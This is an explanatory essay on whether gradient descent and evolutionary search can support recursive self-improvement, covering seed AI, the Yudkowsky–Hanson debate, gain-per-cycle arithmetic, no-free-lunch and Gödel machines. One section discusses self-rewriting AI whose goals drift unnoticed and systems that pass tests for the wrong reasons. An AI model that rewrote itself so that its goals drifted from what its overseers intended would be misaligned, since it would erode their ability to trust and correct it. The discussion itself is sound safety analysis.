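# Whether Gradient-Trained and Evolutionary Methods Can Support Recursive Self-Improvement

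## What recursive self-improvement is, and how the two kinds of search work

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outdid people at every such task would also design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading the term "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly with coining it. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea from 2001 as part of his account of "seed AI", an AI designed from the start to understand and rewrite itself.

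Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which engineers obtain by search. In the method used, gradient descent, a training program starts from random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the network performs well. A second family of search methods, evolutionary algorithms, varies a population of candidates, tests them and keeps the better ones. People disagree about whether either kind of search can support the self-improvement loop Good imagined, partly because they mean different things by the loop.

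### Ordinary learning, one-off improvement and recursion

A spam filter that trains on last month's mail gets better at spotting spam but not at learning, because the rule that turns mail into corrections stays as its programmers wrote it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly separates three sources of better performance: adaptation within a single episode, capability that lasts across tasks, and changes to the learning process itself. A robot that tightens its grip as a cup slips is adapting. If it handles every later cup better, it has acquired a lasting capability. The improvement is recursive only if the robot also learns new grips in a better way than before.

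A system can improve itself and still soon stop improving. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and then processes its own source code. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop getting faster. This is because the faster program contains only the same optimizations as the slower one. Yampolskiy also doesn't count adding hardware as recursive self-improvement, because a system that buys more memory performs better but is no better at improving itself. A system that engineers a faster kind of memory might qualify.

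Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, put the distinction into two equations. Let $h_t$ be what the system does on its tasks after cycle $t$, $B_t$ the choices that govern how it learns (training objective, data selection, optimizer), and $U_t$ the procedure that revises those choices. Then

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad (B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1}),$$

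where $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process, $E$ is new experience and $F$ is feedback on how earlier attempts went. Ordinary machine learning runs the left-hand equation with $B$ fixed. Meta-learning, which uses learning or search to find a better learning rule, also changes $B$, but under a fixed $U$. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that revise $U$ as well and then use the revised version.

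Their running example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add a standing instruction to run the tests first, which changes $h$. It can change the rule that picks examples for its next round of training so that more of them show missed tests being corrected, which changes $B$. Or it can replace the procedure that adjusts such rules, which is the only one of the three that changes $U$. For example, it might search over several candidate rules, where before it made one adjustment based on a count of failures.

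Read literally, that standard is fairly strict. It seems to exclude a model that has become a better programmer and therefore writes better training programs for the next model while following an unchanged written procedure. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets a much lower bar, requiring only that the system modify itself, keep the change, and use the updated system for later tasks and modifications. A loop could meet that bar even if every edit improved its performance on tasks but not its ability to make further edits. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. The test should also require that the alteration be for the better.

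Recursive self-improvement can involve self-modification, successors or both. In self-modification, a system changes its own code, weights or learning rule. A successor is a new system that someone designs or trains with the help of an existing one. Yampolskiy points out that the difference may fade, since most of the source code may be replaced from one generation to the next. It still matters considerably in practice, because a laboratory can test a successor while the old model still runs, whereas an agent that edits itself in place can break the part that does the editing.

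The loop can also include people. Yampolskiy calls a process "direct" when the system makes all the modifications itself and "indirect" when, for instance, human scientists and an AI do the work together. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the whole research operation, including its staff, computers and tests, as the thing that improves. Claims about recursive self-improvement often seem contradictory only because one is about a single program and the other is about a company.

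### Four layers that can change

The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. A large model has many billions of them, all learned in training rather than chosen by engineers.

The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that turn a trained model into an agent, such as the instructions it receives, the files it can search and the program that runs its tests. Changes to the scaffold take effect at once and require few resources to try, but there may be a limit to how much they can improve the agent. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes an agent as a pair of frozen weights and changeable code. It assumes, rather than shows, that any given weights have a maximum quality that no scaffold within the model's reach can exceed. This is plausible, since a scaffold can only arrange and check work that the model is able to produce. Under this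 assumption, raising the maximum requires changing the weights. *SIA* (2026) treats scaffold edits and weight updates as separate ways to improve an agent, and uses both.

Training code consists of the human-readable programs that define a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule. It is tiny compared with the weights it produces. Its drawback is that finding out whether an edit helps requires at least a trial training run.

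The remaining layer is the search procedure, which proposes changes to the other layers and picks the ones to keep. For weights, this is usually gradient descent. For training code, it is a team of engineers or, increasingly, an AI agent with a computing budget. The layers overlap a little, since the rule for gradient descent is part of the training code. The overlap is clearer with a learned optimizer, which is a network trained to replace that hand-written rule. The job a component does in a given loop is what matters, as Pu and colleagues also stress.

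### Gradient descent

Training starts with a measure of error $L$, a single number that says how badly the network does on some examples. The gradient of $L$ is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the slope: how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill,

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}}),$$

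or in words, new weights equal old weights minus step size times gradient. With a single weight and an error of $(w-3)^2$, a start at $w = 5$ gives a slope of 4. A step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 4.6, and the error falls from 4 to 2.56. The next step starts from there.

The method scales because an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together, using about as much computation as a few evaluations of the error, even when there are billions of weights. It requires an error that varies smoothly with the thing it adjusts. The error varies smoothly with weights but not with program text, where deleting one bracket stops the program from running and no slope shows this beforehand. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its attempts, can still adjust the weights when the score is only pass or fail, because it estimates a slope from many attempts. But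 it still adjusts only the weights, so editing a scaffold or a training program requires another kind of search.

### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies, tests and selects candidates. In the standard notation, which Arnold (2007) uses, $\mu$ parents produce $\lambda$ offspring by random changes or recombination, and the best $\mu$ candidates become the next parents. In "plus" selection, the old parents compete alongside their offspring, so the algorithm never loses the best candidate so far. Candidates can be anything a computer can copy, alter and score, such as lists of numbers, circuit layouts or programs. The score comes from an evaluator, the test that decides whether a proposed change stays.

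The simplest version of evolutionary search has one parent and one offspring and dates from the 1960s. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (Auger and Hansen, 2013) describes how it draws a random point near the current one and moves there only if the new point scores better. It also adjusts the typical size of the jump so that a steady fraction of trials succeeds. It never uses a slope. How much this slows the search depends on the problem, and one problem is simple enough to work out in full.

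### A bowl in 1,000 dimensions

Take an error shaped like a perfectly round bowl, $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, with $n = 1{,}000$ weights and the optimum at zero. The gradient at $w$ is $w$ itself. One step of size 0.5 therefore goes from $w$ to $0.5w$ and halves the distance to the optimum, however large $n$ is. (A step size of 1 would land exactly on the optimum. Halving the distance just gives both methods the same job.)

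Now let one-parent mutation try. Write $\rho$ for the distance to the optimum, and let each trial add a random normal number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. Along the line to the optimum, the candidate moves by $\sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal number, so it moves the right way half the time. In the 999 other directions it drifts sideways, and sideways drift only adds distance, about $n\sigma^2/2\rho$ of it. A trial succeeds when the move inward outweighs the drift. Set $\sigma = s\rho/n$ and count failures as zero, and the average fraction of the distance that one trial removes is approximately

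$$\frac{1}{n}\left[s\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2}\right) - \tfrac{s^2}{2}\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2}\right)\right)\right],$$

with $\phi$ and $\Phi$ the density and distribution function of the normal distribution. Shir (2026), in *The Quantum Sphere*, restates this classical result, which is exact in the limit of many dimensions. The best value is $s = 1.224$. About 27% of trials then succeed, and the average gain is $0.2025/n$ per trial.

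For 1,000 weights that comes to 0.02% of the remaining distance. Halving the distance takes $\ln 2 \times 1000/0.2025$, or roughly 3,400 trials, of which about 2,500 fail. The best jump is only about 4% as long as the distance to the optimum, because longer jumps drift too far sideways. These figures are for the favourable case, since in a real search $\rho$ is unknown and $\sigma$ cannot be set perfectly. A traditional rule of thumb is to aim for one success in five trials. At that rate Shir's constant drops to 0.1879, which adds about 270 trials. Even counting all the computation needed for the gradient, gradient descent is about a thousand times more efficient here, and the gap widens in proportion to the number of weights.

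In real problems, the bowl may be steeper in some directions than in others. Morinaga (2021), in *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation*, proves that on such stretched bowls the speed of one-parent mutation depends on the smallest curvature divided by the sum of all the curvatures. If half of the 1,000 directions are a hundred times steeper than the rest, that ratio falls from 1/1,000 to 1/50,500, which suggests that mutation needs about fifty times as many trials. Gradient descent also slows down, because its step has to be small enough for the steep directions. Along the shallow ones, it closes about 1% of the distance per step and needs about 69 steps to halve it.

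Harder problems have multiple valleys, flat stretches and noisy measurements, and some have no slope at all, in which case gradient descent loses its thousandfold advantage. The mutation figure does not transfer neatly either, because it describes blind changes. When a language model writes the variants, as in much current work on agent code, the proposals already reflect what the model has learned about programs, so a formula for random noise can't predict their success rate.

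### Search regularities and no free lunch

Gradient descent does well on the bowl because the slope at one point shows where lower points lie. This is a search regularity, a pattern in a space of possible designs that indicates where better designs are likely to be. Evolution relies on a weaker regularity, which is that small changes to a good candidate are more likely than a fresh random draw to produce another good candidate.

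If the scores have no regularity, no search method has an advantage. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 with their no-free-lunch theorem. All search methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well when averaged, with equal weight, over every possible assignment of scores to a finite set of candidates. For example, suppose designs A, B and C can each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible score tables. If a search tests A and finds a 1, four tables remain. B scores 1 in two of them, and C scores 1 in two of them. The result for A therefore gives no reason to test B before C or C before B, and a cleverer way of choosing would not help.

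The theorem shows that a machine cannot get better at search over all conceivable problems, weighted equally. Nearly all of those problems are pure noise, and nobody needs to solve them. The theorem doesn't cover narrower classes of problems that share some structure, and within such a class one method can beat another by a wide margin, as on the bowl. It therefore doesn't prove that recursive self-improvement is impossible, although people sometimes cite it as proof. *Theory of Evolution Strategies* reports the same trade-off in its own field, with slow convergence on wide classes of functions and fast convergence on more restricted ones.

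The theorem shows that one search procedure can outperform another only by fitting some regularity in the space it searches, and that it will do worse where that regularity fails. A self-improving system searches a space of AI designs, including weights, scaffolds, training programs and learning rules. The weights of large networks must have regularities that gradient descent can use, because training works. No theorem settles whether the space of training programs and learning rules also has regularities, or whether trained or evolved systems can find them.

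### Gain per cycle

Suppose such a system's first round of improvement adds 10 points on some measure of ability. Gain per cycle is one round's improvement divided by the previous round's. If this ratio stays at 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. In general, if the first gain is $g$ and the ratio is a constant $r$ below 1, the gains add up to $g/(1-r)$.

| Gain per cycle | Total after 10 cycles | Total after 50 cycles | Limit |
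|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

Growth is steady at a ratio of 1 and accelerates above 1. Yampolskiy's self-optimizing program, whose gains fall from 20% to 3%, has a ratio of 0.15. The table also shows that it is hard to tell a loop's ratio from a few cycles. Loops with ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 both gain 10 points in the first round, then 9 and 11 in the second, a difference that an ordinary benchmark could easily miss.

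Burtsev's model gives one reason the ratio may change. His "recursive reproduction number" divides the increase in later research productivity from a gain in AI ability, after losses along the way, by the increase in difficulty of the next advance. If a gain could raise productivity by 6%, but only half of that survives review and integration, the actual increase is 3%. If the next advance is also 4% harder, the number is 3/4 and the effect dies away. When the number is above 1, the effect compounds, though possibly only for a while, because rising difficulty can bring the number back down. In his basic model, extra staff or computers speed up progress without changing the number, so fast progress alone is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

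The ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. On a test with a maximum of 100 points, it must eventually fall below 1, whatever happens to the underlying ability. Cunningham and colleagues also place their threshold at 1, but theirs marks exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10% each cycle gains 10, then 11, then 12.1, so its ratio by the measure used here is 1.1. Cycles can also differ in length, so a loop with a ratio of exactly 1 still accelerates in calendar time if each cycle is shorter than the last.

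There are four main views on whether gradient descent and evolution can keep the ratio up. Advocates of seed AI think trained networks and evolved programs are unsuitable, because a system must understand its own design to keep rewriting it. Many meta-learning researchers think these methods can suffice if learning also improves the learning rule. Others think an AI needs to improve only the training code, which it can read, and can leave the weights opaque. Sceptics of self-training think a system trained on its own output will stop improving unless it draws on outside information or builds symbolic models of the world.

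## The case that neural networks and evolution are the wrong material

Yudkowsky's argument for seed AI starts from natural selection, which produced human intelligence without understanding it. He describes evolution as the limiting case of engineering, a process of repeatedly changing a design and testing the result, with no intelligence behind the changes. It worked because it had an enormous amount of time. In his view, an AI from a similar search may be very capable but still badly organized for redesign, whether by its makers or by itself.

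### Design and test with zero intelligence

Mutations are small, random changes at the lowest level of the design, the letters of DNA. No single mutation can move a function into its own module, unless earlier evolution happened to put a large structure under the control of one gene. Selection, by contrast, acts on the whole organism. An animal with a better retina and a worse liver survives or dies as one unit, so a single outcome is the test of thousands of genes. Selection also favours only what worked in the conditions that ancestors met, so a population adapts to colder winters only after the cold has begun to kill, whereas a human designer can anticipate the change.

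Yudkowsky's main argument concerns changes that help only in combination. Suppose a design has 1,000 sites, and each site changes with probability 1/1,000 whenever the design is copied. One particular change then occurs alone in about one copy in 2,700, a particular pair in one in 2.7 million, and a particular trio in one in 2.7 billion. If each change is harmful without the others, selection tends to remove it before the others occur. A programmer, by contrast, can see that two functions must change together and edit both.

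His example is the genetic code. Cells read DNA in triplets called codons. The 64 codons specify only 20 standard amino acids and a stop signal, so many are redundant. Reassigning a redundant codon to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also put the wrong amino acid into every existing protein that relies on that codon. A complex organism would survive the switch only if millions of simultaneous mutations replaced that codon throughout its genome. The exceptions fit this reasoning. Human mitochondria read a few codons differently, but their own DNA encodes only 13 proteins, so each codon affects far fewer proteins.

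Yudkowsky accepts that evolution has become somewhat better at evolving. Bodies that wire and repair themselves tolerate genetic changes better, and sexual reproduction changed how evolution works. A commenter on one of his essays, drawing on a textbook by the physicist David MacKay, objected that he still underrated evolution, because recombination speeds it up by a factor that grows with the square root of the genome's length, or around a thousand for a million sites. Yudkowsky answered that his estimate came from how long evolution on Earth took. The objection matters for the speed of evolution but is less relevant to the genetic-code problem, since recombination is good at bringing together changes that are each useful alone.

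He argues that the resulting design has a huge number of local optimizations and very little reorganization. Evolution never refactors, as programmers regularly do when they restructure working code to make later changes easier. Deliberate human thought is built on much older systems that evolved without it, and people cannot inspect or edit their own neurons.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

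Yudkowsky divides any process of improvement into an improver and the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays constant while the content grows, and each addition makes further additions easier. His main example is human culture, in which knowledge has accumulated at an accelerating rate while the brain has hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, better content makes the improver itself more intelligent. A seed AI that writes a better routine for understanding code can use it on the rest of its code, and eventually on the routine itself.

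He had worked out much of this in September 1998, in emails to the economist Robin Hanson on a mailing list for futurists. In Yudkowsky (1998), *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, human evolution is a case of "A" being optimized by "B", while a seed AI is "C" being optimized by "C". Two days later, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, gave the idea as an equation:

$$y' = P(y).$$

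Here $y$ can stand for the system's ability, $y'$ for how fast it rises, and $P$ for the progress that a system of that ability can make. If the improver is outside the system, the right-hand side depends on evolution or technology and not on $y$.

The outcome depends almost entirely on the shape of $P$, which the equation doesn't specify. For example, a system might start with an ability of 1 and initially improve by 0.1 per month.

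| Monthly rate of progress | Ability after 5 months | After 10 months | After 100 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1$ (constant outside improver) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 11 |
| $0.1\sqrt{y}$ | 1.56 | 2.25 | 36 |
| $0.1y$ | 1.65 | 2.72 | 22,026 |
| $0.1y^2$ | 2.00 | no finite value | |

The lower three rows all describe strong self-improvement, but one of them shows fairly modest growth. Weak self-improvement can be exponential, as Yudkowsky says of culture. So the distinction between weak and strong identifies the kind of loop but not its speed. Yudkowsky offered to bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. He used the equation to show why analogies with biological or economic history might mislead.

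Yudkowsky forecast a series of sudden jumps and bottlenecks, because a gain in intelligence either brings enough further gains to keep the process going or doesn't. In his chapter on AI for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he compared this to the first nuclear reactor. Each neutron there led to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, it would have died out. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI led to 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement would lead to a total of about 1,670 before the process stopped, while at 1.0006 the total would grow without limit. The comparison gives no reason to expect an AI's ratio to be above 1 rather than below it.

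Ordinary gradient descent, like evolution, belongs on the weak side of Yudkowsky's line, because its learning rule stays fixed.

### What he asked for instead

A seed AI would need a fairly deep understanding of its own code, and Yudkowsky describes four stages of this understanding. In the first, the system can rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does. In the second, it understands what code is for, so it can recognize that two differently built data structures do the same job. In the third, it can connect a measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly it retrieves a useful concept, to the algorithm responsible, which lets it invent and test replacements. In the fourth, it can relate what intelligence is to its own thought processes, and those processes to its source code, and can fit a new process into the whole. Even then, its inventions are not guaranteed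 to be better than its programmers'.

Yudkowsky also wanted the system to have a sense modality for code. People recognize a face at once because the visual cortex processes it before conscious thought begins. They have no comparable sense for programs, and Yudkowsky likened a human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time. An AI with this sense could perceive a program's structure directly. He thought such a system might program better than people well before it matched them in general intelligence.

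In this plan, Yudkowsky gave evolved components a minor role inside the AI, providing intuitions or helping it form symbols. The components had to be small because evolution needs a large population, and running a thousand whole AIs takes about a thousand times the computing power of running one. He expected researchers to have enough computing power for a single self-improving AI before they had enough to evolve a thousand. In his fuller account of seed AI, he also allowed directed evolution on separate subtasks with a clear measure of performance, but asked why anyone building an intelligence would keep using an unintelligent search.

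One answer is that an AI cannot help design itself until it works. Yudkowsky recognized this problem. At first, the AI would understand only small pieces of itself, so human programmers would have to do nearly all the early work. He therefore called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, not an easy way to build it. The design of each part the AI improved would then depend partly on the AI's intelligence, so a later gain in intelligence might let it improve the same part again. If it had reworked only a few small parts, this second round of improvement would also be small. Nobody has built a general AI to this specification.

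### The reliability argument

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also argues that, regardless of how fast evolution searches, neural networks and evolutionary programming are unsuitable for building "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. Such an AI would need to go through many cycles of self-improvement, each preserving exactly the same goal. Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks are opaque, so a user cannot tell how a network reaches its decisions. He argued that evolutionary programming produces code that does what its makers asked most of the time, in the circumstances they tested, but may also do something else.

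Small errors become serious when a system rewrites itself many times. Suppose each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, independently of the others. The goal then has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. At 99.9% per rewrite, it has a 90% chance of surviving 100 rewrites but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. Real errors would not be independent, and a system might detect and repair some of them, so these numbers only illustrate why preserving the goal in most rewrites is not enough over a long series.

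Testing does not solve the problem, because a system can pass every test for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky tells the story of a network that supposedly learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It trained on 100 photographs and correctly classified another 100, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own trials. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. He says in a footnote that he could find no first-hand report and that the story may be apocryphal, but networks can fail this way even if the story is false. Self-improvement makes this failure more likely, because a system that becomes much more capable will meet situations that no earlier test contained.

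Yudkowsky instead wanted an AI whose goals and edits to itself could be analysed the way engineers analyse bridges. Engineers cannot tell for every possible structure whether it will carry 30 tons, but they can choose one simple enough to analyse and add a safety margin. Similarly, no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but chip designers reliably build circuits that multiply because they use designs they understand.

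If Yudkowsky is right about opacity, trained networks are poor material for self-improvement that people can trust. The argument does not show that they are incapable of self-improvement, though people sometimes conclude that it does. A system whose goals drift can still become better at improving itself, and this possibility is what worried Yudkowsky.

### How much applies to gradient descent

Yudkowsky aimed the search argument at blind mutation, whereas gradient descent follows a slope. Gradient descent also largely avoids the whole-organism problem, because it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Yudkowsky later drew this contrast himself in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, calling natural selection slow and stupid next to gradient descent because gradient descent uses the derivative.

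Gradient descent can make some changes that help only together. Suppose two settings, $a$ and $b$, start at zero, and the error changes by $a^2 + b^2 - 3ab$ as they move. Raising either one alone to 1 increases the error by 1, but raising both to 1 reduces it by 1. If the settings were genes that could only be off or on, mutating one at a time would get stuck. If they instead vary smoothly and start slightly off balance, at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 lowers $a$ a little at first while raising $b$, then raises both from the fourth step on. It can do this without planning ahead because even a small amount of the combined change reduces the error.

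Gradient descent gets stuck where a partial change does harm. Suppose one component multiplies a signal by $a$, the next multiplies it by $b$, and the output should equal the input. The error is then $(ab-1)^2$, which is zero at both $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$. Suppose also that the negative settings would make some later improvement possible. To reach them from $a = b = 1$ in small steps, $a$ would have to pass through zero, where the signal vanishes and the error rises to 1. Gradient descent makes no change at $a = b = 1$ because the slope there is zero. As in the genetic code, the two components share a convention that neither can abandon alone. A programmer who understood both components would flip the two signs in a single edit.

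A large network might get around such a barrier by building up a second pathway that uses the new convention and then letting the old one fade, so the two-number example does not prove that the barrier would stop a network with billions of weights. But the example does illustrate two parts of Yudkowsky's objection that still hold. Gradient descent adjusts individual weights, the lowest level of the design, and has no operation for reorganizing a module. It also follows the slope of the error on current examples, which does not favor a change whose only benefit is to make later changes easier.

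The fixed improver is less of an obstacle, because researchers can also search for better learning rules. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to another of his interviews, lists attempts to do this, including networks that learn to optimize other networks and then optimize themselves.

A search method can also produce something that lacks the method's own limits. Evolution cannot plan a coordinated redesign, but it produced people, who do so routinely. Gradient descent might likewise produce a network that plans well. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs the further premise that a planner made this way cannot understand its own construction well enough to redesign it. Humans are some evidence for that premise, since we have not learned to reprogram our brains. But they are weak evidence about networks, because engineers can copy, read out and change a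 network's weights at will.

### Hanson's many small insights

Hanson doubted that deep understanding would matter as much as Yudkowsky supposed. In 1998 he argued that if AI progress came mostly from half a dozen big insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at building AI as the experts. He said that building AI instead took years of reading and experience, which suggested a great many small insights. Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand. He then summed up several AI breakthroughs in one sentence each, describing neural networks as catching a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.

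Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, whose rules of thumb could be used to improve rules of thumb. Yudkowsky considered it a big win. Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded that the field had already achieved most of its big wins, and had moved on to Cyc, a project to collect common-sense knowledge piece by piece. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

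In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter again on their blogs, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. From 1962 Engelbart planned for a team to build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and so on. In 1968 the team demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing. It understood the coming technology years before nearly everyone else, but never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He added that a system able to change its own deepest level might still lack the wisdom to make useful changes there.

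Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough because too little of the team's output fed back into the improver. A better computer mouse, for example, doesn't change the engineer's brain. Hanson asked what evidence supported giving such weight to changes in the improver. If they mattered most, he argued, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but he saw speedups of similar size from all three. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to measure how fast adaptations and knowledge improve, which population and economic output capture poorly. That may well be true, but it leaves his theory with few historical tests it could fail.

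If Hanson is right, the seed AI view is somewhat weaker, because a search that makes thousands of small improvements needs no grand redesign, and gradient descent is very good at small improvements. But a fast self-improvement loop also becomes less likely, since an isolated system would have to find for itself what a whole community usually supplies. Modern networks don't clearly support either side. The training program is short enough to look like a compact insight, but the weights it produces hold a vast number of learned details that nobody wrote down.

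### Capable AI from the methods he set aside

The most obvious reply to Yudkowsky's position is that today's trained networks write and repair programs without having the architecture he described. This reply succeeds against part of his position. In 2008 he said the early hope that backpropagation would produce intelligent networks was like alchemy. His essays in that year's debate similarly complained that neural-network researchers could not explain step by step how their methods would lead to intelligence. The complaint was fair, but the methods went much further without such an explanation than his comparison suggested.

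He had not claimed that AI without understanding was impossible. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he wrote that better hardware reduces the understanding a researcher needs. Natural selection was his extreme case, with no understanding and enormous computation. He also described a route to catastrophe in which researchers pile up working algorithms until they have an intelligent system that none of them deeply understands. In the debate he accepted that simulating evolution would eventually produce AI, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He also thought well of statistical learning, because its researchers could often state which regularity an algorithm exploits.

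The success of trained networks does little to weaken Yudkowsky's reliability argument, because he was warning about this kind of success. His colleague Nate Soares later applied the same worry to language models in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, where he expects their inner workings to be full of "coincidences and hacks".

The claim about seed AI has held up less well. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement needed an intelligent core that people would have to design. But training has produced systems that can program well enough to do at least some of the core's work. These systems cannot read their own weights as a programmer reads code, but they can read and edit the code used to train their successors.

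## The case for systems that learn to improve their own learning

Under Yudkowsky's distinction, gradient descent is weak self-improvement only while its learning rule stays fixed, and many meta-learning researchers want the system to learn that rule too. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this idea for more than three decades. He started from the observation that people think about how they learn and adapt it to the problem, rather than relying only on the ways of learning they were born with. He still sees few obstacles in principle. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes him as saying that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power".

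### A network that rewrites its own weights

Normally a separate training program reads a network's errors and changes its weights. Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), gave both jobs to the network. His design is a recurrent network, meaning that its activity at each moment feeds into the next, and it has some unusual inputs and outputs. Special inputs carry the network's latest errors. Every weight has an address in binary digits. One group of outputs spells out an address, and another special input then shows the current value of the weight at that address. A separate group of outputs spells out the address of a weight to change, and one more output sets the size of the change:

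$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\!\left(\lVert \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij}) - \mathrm{mod}(t)\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $\Delta(t)$ is the size of the change, $\mathrm{mod}(t)$ is the address on the outputs, and $\mathrm{adr}(w_{ij})$ is the weight's address. The function $g$ is 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 when they don't. In a network with eight weights, outputs of 1, 0, 1 and a $\Delta$ of 0.2 would add 0.2 to weight 101 and barely change the others. The weights that control the addressing have addresses too, so the network can also change how it changes itself.

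At first the weights are random, and the network makes no sensible use of its ability to change them. The training program runs the network through a sequence of examples, during which the network changes its own weights, and adds up the errors. It then calculates how the total would have differed if each *starting* weight had been slightly higher, including the effect of all the self-made changes that would have followed. Finally, it adjusts the starting weights slightly in the direction that reduces the total. Starting weights that lead to useful self-modification give a lower total, so gradient descent moves toward them.

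This partly answers the objection that gradient descent doesn't reinforce changes whose only benefit is to make later changes easier. If an early self-modification helps the network learn faster later in the same sequence, it lowers the total error, so training reinforces it. Benefits that would arrive after the sequence ends still have no effect on training.

The wiring, the addressing scheme, the error measure and the gradient rule that adjusts the starting weights all stay fixed. During training, each new sequence begins from the adjusted starting weights, so the network's changes to itself last for only one sequence. The network can therefore improve its own learning within a sequence, but ordinary gradient descent carries the improvement from one sequence to the next.

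The training program also has to track how every current weight depends on every starting weight, which takes a million numbers for 1,000 weights and a trillion for a million weights. Schmidhuber warned that the search had many local minima, where every small change makes things worse although better settings exist elsewhere. He presented the network as a thought experiment to show that such learning rules were possible. Another problem, which Bukatin (2020) raises in *Synergy between AI-generating algorithms and dataflow matrix machines*, is that a network has far fewer outputs than weights. Giving each weight an address gets around this, since 20 binary outputs can pick out any of a million weights, but the network then changes roughly one weight at a time. It also becomes sensitive to noise, because one wrong digit changes the wrong weight.

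### Programs that write their own offspring

In most evolutionary algorithms, engineers write the rule that turns parents into offspring, but in autoconstructive evolution, a term coined by the computer scientist Lee Spector, each candidate program builds its own offspring. Spector's system uses Push, a programming language in which programs can handle code as data. When a candidate runs, the code it leaves in a particular storage area becomes its child. One program might copy itself with a few small changes, while another might recombine whole blocks. Programs whose method of reproduction tends to produce good children leave more descendants, so selection also acts on the method.

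Older artificial-life systems such as Tierra and Avida have a simpler form of this. Their programs copy themselves one instruction at a time, usually without errors, and the variation comes from random mutations.

Spector's system keeps the selection test and the language fixed, much as Schmidhuber's network keeps its error measure and wiring fixed. Early evidence suggests that methods of reproduction change substantially over a run. This does not show that they improve, because a lineage can change how it reproduces without getting better at finding good programs.

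### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a system that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher. Its code includes axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is the measure of success to maximize. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

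$$u(\text{run the rewrite now}) > u(\text{continue with the present program}),$$

where $u$ is expected utility. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher by the old one.

If the machine keeps its present program, it also keeps searching for better rewrites. A valid proof therefore has to show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for an alternative, which keeps the machine from accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one. The proof also has to account for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that each self-change is globally optimal, though this is relative to the axioms and to what the initial proof searcher could have found.

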